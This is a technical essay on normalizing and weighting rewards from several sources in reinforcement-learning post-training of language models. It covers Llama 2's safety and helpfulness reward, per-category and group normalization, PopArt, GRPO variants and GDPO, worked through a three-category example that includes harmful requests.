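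Like *Olmo 3*, the more recent GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty, according to Lambert. In work on agents that use a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Without a penalty, the ideal response to each prompt is the one with the highest score, whatever the score's unit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average score causes this pull towards a narrow set of outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

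Scale still matters in these systems, because real training is finite and categories share parameters. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a toy model, trained without a KL penalty, that chooses between two actions in two similar contexts. The correct action is different in each context. When both contexts get equal training, the model learns to choose according to the context. When one gets more, the model also develops a general preference for that context's action, which can make it choose wrongly in the other context for a long time.

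The analysis varies each context's share of training, not the scale of the scores, but in its equations the share multiplies each context's contribution to the update, just as a change of scale would. In an equivalent failure, a language model might learn a general habit of complying from heavily weighted open-ended prompts and apply it to harmful requests.

### Why equal spreads can still produce unequal gradients

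The effective-weight calculation assumed that g, the update at unit spread, is about equally long in every category. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found large differences in gradient length that neither the scale of the scores nor the share of prompts can explain.

These researchers, most of them at Meta, trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on two mixtures. One combined programming, mathematics, financial questions and Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number. The other combined three mathematics datasets, ranging from basic arithmetic to competition problems. In every task, an answer scored 1 if it was correct, 0.1 if it was wrong but in the right format, and 0 if it was in the wrong format. The researchers sampled the tasks with equal probability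 and used GRPO, which normalizes each advantage by dividing it by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

To measure the size of a task's gradient, they split its responses into halves, computed the gradient for each half and took the dot product of the two. Squaring the full-batch gradient would have added random noise to the result. To save computation, they used only the last attention block, but they also checked the first and middle blocks of the smaller Qwen model and found the same tasks dominant there.

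With Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for mathematics. In the other mixture, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the other datasets. The effective weight depends on the gradient's length, which was up to about 3.9 times as large in the first case and 5.7 times in the second. The other two models also showed an imbalance.

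Unequal gradients might be desirable if the larger ones came from tasks where the model had most to gain. Wu and colleagues compared gradients with learning gains, meaning the rise in a task's average reward around a given step. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the largest gradients in its mixture throughout training, although its gains were the smallest in the second half.

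In a second test, they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, while keeping every task's share at 10% or more. If training on those tasks offered the most improvement, average accuracy should have risen.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, sampling by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
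| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are small. The Llama model's average over the four domains was 2.9 points lower than with equal sampling even at a setting where the sampling was nearly identical, so chance alone could account for most of the results in the table. The researchers do not claim that sampling by gradient is consistently worse, and they did not test the opposite adjustment, which would reduce the influence of tasks with large gradients. The direct comparison with learning gains is stronger evidence than these accuracy results.

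The cause of the imbalance is unknown. Within a task, gradients grew with the average absolute advantage, but at the same advantage they were much larger for financial questions than for mathematics. Average reward and the lengths of prompts and responses did not explain the differences either. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such differences. The variance of the scores determines the size of the advantages, but the gradient also depends on ∇ log π, which can differ systematically between domains.

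One possible cause is how similar the directions are in which a task's prompts push the parameters. If 100 prompts push equally hard in the same direction, their average push is as strong as a single one. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and the average is about a tenth as strong. Basic arithmetic problems resemble one another more than competition problems do, which would fit the result, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

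A large gradient need not mean a large gain. For a broad class of functions, the squared gradient divided by the remaining room for improvement lies between two constants that depend on the function's curvature. Within a task, a larger gradient therefore tends to mean more room for improvement. But these constants can differ between tasks, so comparing two tasks' gradients doesn't reliably show which task has more room for improvement.

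With these findings added to the formula, a category's weight is proportional to its share of the prompts times the spread of its scores times the length of g, so doubling its scores still doubles its contribution. In the example, harmful requests get 2.7% of the weight if g is equally long for every category. If their g were 5.7 times as long as the others', the largest ratio in the study, they would get about 14%, still less than half their share of the prompts. If the others' g were 5.7 times as long as theirs, they would get 0.5%. The study covered only tasks with checkable answers and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the factor for safety prompts could be different.

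### What equal spread can guarantee

Dividing each category's scores by their spread makes the effective weights independent of the scores' units and gives declared weights a clear meaning. In the example, doubling the declared weight of harmful requests on the raw scores would raise their effective weight only from 2.7% to 5.3%. After normalization, the effective weights would equal the shares of prompts (30%, 50% and 20%), and the same doubling would raise the effective weight of harmful requests from 30% to 46%. These figures still assume that g has the same length in every category.

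Equalizing the spread of scores does not change the shapes of their distributions, so extreme scores still produce extreme gradients, as *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out. For example, at unit spread, a success that occurs once in a hundred attempts has an advantage of about 10, whereas one that occurs half the time has an advantage of 1. In the data of Lv and colleagues, dividing by each task's spread reduced the standard deviation of average absolute advantages across tasks from 54% of the mean to 18%. Differences in shape may be one reason the averages did not become fully equal.

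The spread also has to be up to date, because a figure from the start of training becomes wrong as success rates change. But if the spread were updated constantly, a category in which the model has little left to learn would keep its full weight, and dividing by the spread would enlarge whatever small differences remained between the model's responses, including noise.

Equal spread cannot guarantee equal gradients, since Wu and colleagues found their gradient imbalance even though GRPO had already normalized the advantages. Developers who want a category to receive a particular share of the update would need to measure its gradient directly. Some methods do this and adjust the gradients before combining them, but equal gradients may not be the right target either, because gradients tracked learning gains only weakly.

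## Whitening the whole batch and normalizing each category separately

Whitening subtracts a mean from every score and divides by a standard deviation. If both statistics are computed over the whole batch, the mismatch between categories remains. Computing them separately for each category removes the imbalance in score spread, but the per-category statistics can cause other problems.

### Llama 2's combined reward

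*Llama 2* is the best-known early system that whitened scores from two routed reward sources. Meta tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. It used the safety score for every response to a tagged prompt and for any other response whose safety score was below 0.15, and it used the helpfulness score for the rest.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses (recall). The 45% it missed mattered only on untagged prompts, where they would have kept their helpfulness scores. Precision was probably lower on those prompts. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were unsafe, and where unsafe responses are rarer, a larger share of the responses below the threshold are false alarms.

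The threshold also means that two sources can score responses to the same prompt, so this is not pure routing, and the units of the two models can affect rankings. Meta used the models' raw outputs, which the paper writes as the logit of a probability:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit reverses the sigmoid. A very unhelpful answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 has a logit of −2.9. If its safety score dropped from 0.16 to 0.14, the reward would be based on the safety score instead and would *rise* to −1.8. Taking the lower of the two scores would have avoided this.

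Meta then whitened the result. The paper's stated reasons are to increase stability and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. The second reason is easy to reconstruct. The penalty strength β sets how many points a given amount of drift subtracts from the score, and whitening makes one point equal to one standard deviation of the batch's scores, whatever scale the reward model uses. Meta kept retraining its reward models as new labels came in, so without whitening, the same β would have given the penalty a different weight relative to the reward each time. Meta set β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models.

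Neither reason concerns the balance between safety and helpfulness. The paper's account of its reinforcement learning also includes no comparison with an otherwise identical run without whitening, so it doesn't show what whitening contributed.

### What pooled whitening does to the example

In the example with three categories, the mean of all the scores in the batch is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.37

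The spread of scores within categories contributes 2.04 to the variance, and the differences between the categories' means contribute 2.68. The total is 4.71, which gives a standard deviation of 2.17. More than half of the variance therefore comes from where each source places its scores, which is unrelated to the quality of the responses.

| Category | Mean before | Spread before | Mean after | Spread after |
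|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.68 | 0.05 |
| Open-ended requests | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.86 | 0.18 |

Every response to a harmful request now scores close to −0.68. Even a perfect refusal gets −0.63, which is lower than the −0.17 for an open-ended answer one spread below its category's average. Whitening divided every spread by 2.17, so the ratios between them and the effective weights do not change. Harmful requests still have an effective weight of only 2.7%.

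Unlike whitening, the logit can change these ratios, because it stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 differ by 0.1, but their logits differ by 1.2. If the safety classifier in the example output logits, its spread would be roughly 1.1, and harmful requests would get about 24% of the weight. So in a recipe like Llama 2's, using logits instead of probabilities probably does more to balance the categories than whitening does. Logits don't work for a checking program that returns 0 or 1, because the logits of those values are infinite.

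### When a baseline removes the offset

The new means of −0.68, 0.75 and −0.86 are a side effect of pooling. If the algorithm used the whitened scores directly as advantages, it would push down the probability of every response to a harmful request, the best refusal almost as hard as the worst compliance. These pushes cancel over many samples, but not within one batch. The offset accounts for more than 99% of the mean squared advantage on harmful requests, so the noise it adds is much larger than the useful differences of about 0.05.

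PPO's value network can learn the offset. Once it predicts −0.68 for harmful requests, a perfect refusal gets the correct advantage of 0.05. But the prediction has to be very accurate, because an error of 0.05 is as large as the entire spread for harmful requests, though only about a twentieth of the spread for open-ended ones. The batch mean also varies from step to step, by about 1/√512, or 0.04, in whitened units for a batch of 512 independent scores, the batch size in *Llama 2*. The network cannot predict this variation, which is nearly as large as the spread for harmful requests.

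A baseline computed from the prompt's own responses removes the offset exactly, since all the responses in a group share it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied whole-batch whitening with three algorithms, one of which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. They trained models on school mathematics and on college-level questions from at least 48 subjects, and subtracted the KL penalty after whitening so that β had a stable meaning. Whole-batch whitening suits this work better than it suits the example because, in each run, one kind of verifier scored every response from 0 to 1, so rewards for all subjects were in the same units.

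### Group mean with batch deviation

Some developers combine the two sets of statistics, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation:

A = (r − group mean) / batch deviation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, recommend this after testing normalization methods on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation of such a group is tiny and dividing by it inflates the update. The standard deviation of the whole batch, which in their runs held 128 prompts with eight responses each, is much steadier. Together with a change in how the loss averages over tokens, the method achieved higher average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than GRPO and a popular variant of it.

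*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, compares dividing by the standard deviation of a minibatch, dividing by that of a group, and not dividing at all. It found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how response length grew. Mistral chose the minibatch version because dividing by group standard deviations gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

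Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their result is weak evidence about a mixture of reward sources. In the example, subtracting the group mean removes the offsets, but dividing by one number for the whole batch leaves the spreads still in the ratio 1 to 20 to 4. Adam largely cancels such a common factor, which may be why Magistral reports no difference between minibatch normalization and none.

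### Separate statistics for each category

Per-category normalization replaces the common divisor with one for each category. For a system that samples several responses to each prompt, one step looks like this:

1. Score every response with the reward source for its prompt's category, k.
2. Subtract the group's mean from each score.
3. Square these differences, average the squares over all the responses in the category, and take the square root. The result, s_k, is the category's typical score spread.
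4. Divide each difference from step 2 by s_k.
5. Multiply by the declared weight, w_k.

The advantage is then

A = w_k × (r − group mean) / s_k

In the example, a response one spread above average now has an advantage of 1 in every category when the declared weights are equal. Each category's effective weight is its share of the prompts times its declared weight, divided by the total:

| Method | Harmful requests | Open-ended requests | Mathematics |
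|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, or whitening over the batch | 2.7% | 90.1% | 7.2% |
| Per-category normalization, equal declared weights | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Per-category normalization, declared weights of 1.33, 0.8 and 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Designers can aim for particular shares by dividing each category's target by its share of the prompts, as the last row shows. The figures again assume that categories with equal spread have equally long gradients.

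The declared weight has to be applied after the division, because the division would cancel any weight already applied to the scores. Dividing all the advantages by a batch-wide deviation after step 5 is harmless because it scales every category by the same factor.

Step 3 uses the within-prompt measure of spread from Lv and colleagues. A deviation pooled over the whole category would give a different result. Suppose a model solves half of its mathematics problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The spread on each prompt is 0.3, but the pooled deviation is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 would leave a within-prompt spread of 0.6 instead of 1, so mathematics would have 40% less influence than intended.

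The error can be similar for preference reward models. If half of the variance in a model's scores lies between prompts, a share within the range that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured, the pooled standard deviation is √2 times the standard deviation within prompts. The category then has 71% of its intended influence relative to a category with no between-prompt variance.

### Running statistics and PopArt

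The statistics can come from the current batch, a running average over many batches, or a fixed dataset. Running averages have been used the longest. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, used them to train a single agent on 57 Atari games, well before the same problem came up in language models. Rewards in one game can be thousands of times larger than in another, so without normalization a few games dominated the agent's training.

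PopArt tracks a mean μ and a mean square ν for each game. After each new return G, which is the total of the discounted future rewards, it updates them by a small fraction η:

μ ← (1 − η)μ + ηG

ν ← (1 − η)ν + ηG²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The advantage is (G − μ)/σ − n, where n is the value network's prediction of the normalized return. The value network has a separate output for each game, but the policy does not receive a label identifying the game.

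Whenever μ or σ changes, the same return has a different normalized value, so the value network's earlier predictions become slightly wrong. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time, so that the prediction in the original units, σn + μ, stays exactly the same, where n is the network's normalized output. If σ doubles, for instance, the weights of that layer halve.

| Benchmark | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
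|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 tasks in a 3D environment (mean) | 60.6% | 73.5% |

A score of 100% equals human performance. Clipping, the usual remedy at the time, limits each reward to a fixed range. This changes the goal, because an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect many rewards rather than large ones. It also only partly equalizes the games, because some give rewards far more often than others.

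The second row is the clearest evidence that differences in scale alone can ruin training on a mixture. Hessel and colleagues tuned the training settings of both agents automatically, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably does not explain the 0.3%. But the scales there differed several thousandfold, compared with twentyfold in the example, so the benefit for language models could be correspondingly smaller. Dai, Chen and colleagues wrote in *QoQ-Med* (2025) that researchers had not yet adapted such methods to language models.

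### Fixed statistics

Yan and colleagues proposed the simplest source of statistics, a reference dataset. Before training, they score HH-RLHF with each reward model and record the mean and variance. During training, they normalize each model's scores with those figures. They designed this method for combining several reward models on the same response, but the resulting standard deviations could equally serve as the divisors s_k under routing. The method's effect on a trained model is unknown.

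Fixed statistics have no sampling noise during training, and a change in a category's scores always reflects a change in the responses. However, the reference responses come from other models and may vary much more in quality than those of the model being trained. If they do, the recorded deviation is too large and the category gets too little weight. The deviations that Yan and colleagues recorded also include differences between prompts, which has the consequences described above.

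When a source's limits are known, some researchers rescale its scores to run from 0 to 1. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this for a scheduler that chooses training prompts, and describe normalizing rewards as good practice in older work on multi-task learning. As already described, equal ranges favour sources such as checkers, which is a drawback when balancing categories. If the reward model in the example had the same limits as the Llama 3 reward model that Yan and colleagues measured, rescaling would shrink its spread from 2 to 0.07 and leave the other two unchanged. The effective weights would become 21%, 23% and 56%, so mathematics, the smallest category, would dominate.

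A result from distillation suggests that fixed divisors can work well if their values are right. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) trains one student model from several specialist teachers, whose feedback differs in spread because each was trained differently. Its method normalizes the feedback for each domain with batch statistics. Fixed domain weights close to the multipliers the method had measured gave comparable performance for students of 9 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from limiting the feedback on instruction following, not from amplifying mathematics alone. The practical advantage of measuring the statistics during training was avoiding a search for good weights at each model size.

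### ReCal's per-dataset step

There is little direct evidence from reinforcement learning of language models. The most relevant ablation is in *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide which of six other language models to consult about a question. The method first applies group normalization to each reward component, such as correctness or format, and sums the results using declared weights. It then multiplies each group's advantages by a factor that is larger when the group's rewards vary more. Finally, it normalizes the advantages within each dataset by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

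Removing the last two steps lowered average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets from 48.1% to 45.6%. Yu and colleagues removed them together, so it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point drop came from losing the per-dataset step. That step also had little mismatch to correct, because the training data came from only two datasets and the same reward functions scored both.

Subtracting the dataset's mean in this step changes nothing, because the advantages in every group already add up to zero. Group normalization has also removed most of the differences in scale, so dividing by the dataset's standard deviation mainly adjusts for the share of groups whose rewards vary. If 90% of a dataset's groups have identical rewards and the advantages in the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation across the whole dataset is about 0.32, and dividing by it makes the remaining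 advantages roughly three times as large. A dataset with few informative prompts therefore keeps its full influence, but that influence is concentrated on those few prompts.

### Weighting by frequency

Several methods described as balancing domains correct for how common each domain is, not for how widely its scores vary. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which distils specialist teachers into a 35-billion-parameter agent, averages the loss within each domain and then across domains, so that a domain does not gain influence by having more samples. In *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues multiply each domain's rewards by a weight that depends on p, the domain's share of the prompts. They tried 1/p, log(1 + 1/p) and the square of that logarithm, and log(1 + 1/p) did best on average.

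Neither approach corrects a mismatch of units. In the example, the logarithmic weights would raise the effective weight of harmful requests from 2.7% to 3.4%. Weights of 1/p, which have the same effect as averaging within domains first, would raise it to 4%, but open-ended requests would still have 80% of the weight.

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel a declared weight applied to the rewards, so Zhou and colleagues leave that division out. Their experiments used only 0-or-1 rewards and gave one of four domains 75% of the 4,000 training prompts. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets and four such mixtures. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, is the closer comparison for the domain weights because it does not divide by the standard deviation or the response length.

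| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Domain weights only | Domain and difficulty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.0% | 64.9% | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |

Compared with Dr. GRPO, domain weights alone raised one model's score by about a point, lowered another's by slightly more and made no difference to the third. This may be partly because the lopsided mixtures did little damage even without the weights. With ordinary GRPO, the smallest model averaged 46.7% after training on a balanced mixture and between 45.8% and 46.4% on the lopsided ones.

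Dai and colleagues add difficulty to frequency in a model that reads medical images, heart traces and text. After group normalization, they divide each advantage by

√N × mean score

where N is the number of questions from that domain in the batch. They do the same for clusters of similar questions within a domain, then rescale the whole batch to a standard deviation of 1. Rare domains and those with low scores therefore get more weight. The complete method raised average F1, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, by up to 43% over methods such as GRPO.

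Dividing by a mean score makes sense only if zero has a meaning, as it does for a checker. For a preference reward model, the result depends on an arbitrary zero point. Lowering all the reward model's scores in the example by 3.5 would reduce the mean from 4 to 0.5 and make the domain factor eight times as large. If the mean became negative, the formula would replace it with a tiny positive constant, and the domain could account for nearly all of the update.

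### Small, changing and nearly solved categories

Dividing by a category's own spread works badly when that spread is hard to estimate. Suppose a batch contains five prompts from a rare safety category, with eight responses to each, and each response has a 2% chance of being unsafe. About 45% of such batches contain no unsafe response, so in those batches the category has no spread and contributes nothing. When a whole batch has no spread, Su and colleagues set all the normalized rewards to zero, which at least avoids dividing by zero.

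The batches that do contain unsafe responses have a less obvious problem: four failures produce no stronger a correction overall than one. If one response is unsafe, the category's deviation is 0.15 and that response gets an advantage of −5.9. If four responses to different prompts are unsafe, the deviation doubles and each gets −3.0, so the mean squared advantage is the same in both batches. A running average fixes this. With η at 1%, it covers roughly the last 100 batches, or about 80 unsafe responses at this rate. Every failure then gets an advantage of about −6.7, however many there are in the batch.

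But a longer average responds more slowly to changes in the model. *Llama 2* trained for 200 to 400 steps, so an average over 100 batches would have covered at least a quarter of the run. Hessel and colleagues argue that one cannot normalize rewards in advance, because their size and frequency change as the agent improves.

The problem is most extreme with fixed statistics. Suppose the starting model refuses only 1% of harmful requests, and a classifier scores each response 0 or 1. The initial spread is 0.1. By the time the model refuses half of them, the spread is 0.5, and dividing the scores by the original 0.1 gives a normalized spread of 5. In the example, the effective weight of harmful requests would climb from 30% to 68% with no change to the declared weights. If the model instead started at 50% and improved to 99%, the weight would fall to about 8%. That fall may be welcome, but the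 climb in the first case could crowd out the other categories.

Up-to-date statistics have the opposite weakness: they magnify noise when a category is nearly solved. Suppose the model now refuses every harmful request well, and the classifier's scores vary only between about 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the wording. With a spread of 0.01, normalization multiplies these differences by 100. Harmful requests keep 30% of the weight, but now they train the model to use whichever phrases happen to score higher. ReCal and similar methods add a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero, but it is usually far too small to help here.

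A minimum value for s_k helps more. With a minimum of 0.05, the normalized spread in this case would be 0.2 and the category's weight would drop to about 8%. The minimum has to be in the source's own units, so developers need to know roughly how large a difference is noise for that source. They could estimate this by scoring several rewordings of the same refusal.

For 0-or-1 rewards, success rates of 1% and 99% give the same spread, so a minimum on s_k would shrink the weight of a category the model has barely begun to learn as much as that of a nearly solved one. To tell the two apart, developers also need to check the category's average score and reduce the declared weight only when that average is close to its maximum.

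## Normalizing within the responses to one prompt

Per-category normalization needs an up-to-date estimate of every category's spread. GRPO's original advantage avoids this by taking both statistics from the responses to a single prompt:

A = (r − group mean) / group deviation

Multiplying a source's scores by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by 100, and adding a constant changes neither. So when one source scores all the responses to a prompt, a difference in units between categories has no effect. In the example with three categories, every group has a spread of 1 after normalization, so the effective weights are 30%, 50% and 20%, the same as under per-category normalization.

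Group normalization also corrects shifts of unit within one source, which category statistics cannot do. The reward model that gave three limericks 5, 6 and 7, and three equally varied explanations of photosynthesis 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, now produces advantages of −1, 0 and 1 in both cases. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, where G is the number of responses. Dividing by G scales all the advantages in a group by the same factor.)

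### Near-ties and groups without a gradient

The same operation causes a problem when the reward's unit stays the same and the responses are close in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 with one that scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05, so both groups get advantages of −1, 0 and 1. Three responses of nearly equal quality then affect the model's update as strongly as three that range from useless to excellent.

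Small gaps between judged scores are often noise. Weng and colleagues had language-model judges score the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped in 18.6% of cases. Adding programs that check explicit constraints, such as a word limit, reduced this to 11.8%. A flipped sign does little harm when the score gap is tiny, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes that gap count as much as a large one.

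When all the responses to a prompt get the same score, the group contributes no gradient, so a category's effective weight depends on how often its groups contain unequal scores. Suppose that each group has eight responses, that a safety classifier returning 0 or 1 passes 98% of responses to harmful requests, and that the model solves each mathematics problem half the time.

| Category | Share of prompts | Groups with unequal scores | Effective weight |
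|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| Open-ended requests | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 99% | 27% |

A preference reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so open-ended requests lose no weight. Harmful requests lose most of theirs. If the group size were raised to 16 responses per prompt, 28% of the safety groups would contain a failure and the category's weight would rise to about 11%. These figures assume that groups with unequal scores have equally long gradients, which Wu and colleagues found to be false for several tasks trained with GRPO.

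*Multi-Task GRPO* measures this effect in a mixture of three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, in which the model infers a transformation rule from three examples. ARC had a much higher share of prompts without a gradient than Zebra. Refilling the batch with new prompts, as *Olmo 3* does, makes the imbalance worse, because the replacements come mostly from tasks that rarely lose prompts.

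The paper's sampler instead fixes each task's share after the discarding:

1. Draw a target number of informative prompts for each task, using the task weights.
2. Generate responses and discard every group whose rewards are all the same.
3. Sample more prompts for the tasks that fall short, until every task reaches its target or the sampling budget runs out.

To save time, the sampler estimates each task's discard rate ρ and multiplies its initial sampling weight by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a limit. This factor would be 6.7 for the harmful requests in the table above, so the correction can require a lot of extra generation.

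The method also raises the weights of tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. The GRPO loss can't measure performance because it is near zero both when every response fails and when every response succeeds, so the method uses the average reward as well as the change in the loss.

With nine puzzle tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, the sampler and the changing weights together raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards uninformative prompts. This setting lowered average accuracy. In a more varied mixture with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat DAPO by 12.6 points on the worst task and reached DAPO's final score on that task in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3. Every task had checkable answers, so it is unclear how well the reweighting would work with preference rewards.

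### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), it omits the division to avoid a bias tied to question difficulty, and DeepSeek-V3.2 does the same. Dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which Mistral also wanted to avoid. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, division multiplies the advantages by 1.9 when four responses succeed, but by 2.8 when only one succeeds or only one fails.

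Weng and colleagues also leave out the division. Their reward averages a rubric score, an overall quality score and, where a prompt has explicit constraints, the share of constraints that a response satisfies. All three run from 0 to 1. The advantage is

A = 6 × (r − group mean)

which matches ordinary group normalization for a group whose deviation is 1/6. They compared the two methods in a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Both started out similarly, but the version without division later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The comparison covers one configuration, with a different judge from the one in their main experiments, and comes as training curves. It is modest evidence that real differences in spread are worth keeping.

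Their training prompts cover instruction following, writing and decision support, but one procedure scores them all on the same range. If the rewards had different units, leaving out the division would bring back the imbalance of the raw scores.

Dividing by a typical spread for the whole category keeps the units equal without treating near-ties as large gaps. If a category contained only Weng and colleagues' two groups, its typical spread would be 0.36. The first group would get advantages of −1.4, 0 and 1.4, and the second −0.14, 0 and 0.14. The category's spread is the better divisor if a difference of 0.1 from the source means much the same on every prompt, but the group's own spread is better if the source's unit changes from prompt to prompt, as in the photosynthesis case.

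### Adding several rewards before normalizing

So far, each prompt has had one reward source. When a route activates several, ordinary GRPO adds their scores and normalizes the total, and the mismatch survives inside the total. Let w_k be the declared weight of reward k, σ_k its deviation within the group, and z_k its normalized score. If σ_total is the deviation of the weighted total, then

A = sum over rewards of (w_k × σ_k / σ_total) × z_k

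Each reward's influence is therefore proportional to its declared weight times its standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula. In the earlier case of a delicate medical question, suppose the safety probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, the helpfulness score has one of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal declared weights, the multipliers on their normalized scores are 0.05 for safety and 1.00 for helpfulness. The final division rescales the total but doesn't change this 1 to 20 ratio.

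GDPO, which NVIDIA published in January 2026, changes the order of operations:

1. Normalize each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its declared weight and add the results.
3. Whiten these totals over the whole batch.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses and two 0-or-1 rewards. If one response satisfies neither reward and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their deviation 0.71, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response satisfies both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the deviation doubles as well and the advantages stay the same. GDPO normalizes each reward to −0.71 and 0.71 first, so in the second case they add up to −1.41 and 1.41. Satisfying two rewards now earns twice the push of satisfying one. (The figures are from before step 3, which rescales every group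 alike.)

The paper also counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces far more, but the extra distinctions are not always accurate. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0, 0 on the first reward and 0, 1, 1, 0 on the second. The first three responses each satisfy one reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the first response 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because success on the first reward is rarer in this group. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which applies GDPO to image captions, proves in general that summing first makes responses with equal totals indistinguishable, and treats this as a loss of information. But if the designers chose the sum because they meant those responses to be equally good, GDPO departs from their intention.

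One of Liu and colleagues' examples is incorrect. They write that GDPO yields nonzero advantages for three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. But the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct format and one for the correct call. They also trained models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens.

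| Test | Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row. On AIME both methods lowered accuracy, because training with the length reward made the models write much less. For example, the share of DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO.

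Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division on the smaller tool-calling model. Its accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's, but its answers never had the correct format. They attribute this to instability, but the difference in reward scale could explain it more specifically. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the ratio between two rewards within that group, but it does enlarge the advantages in groups where only the format varies. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness probably outweighed the groups where only the format varied. This would also explain why leaving out the division didn't cause the same problem in Weng and colleagues' run, where every reward had the same range.

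Even when each reward is normalized, its weight may not have the intended effect. The length reward was much easier to satisfy than the correctness reward, and DeepSeek-R1-7B favoured it. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect, raising GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

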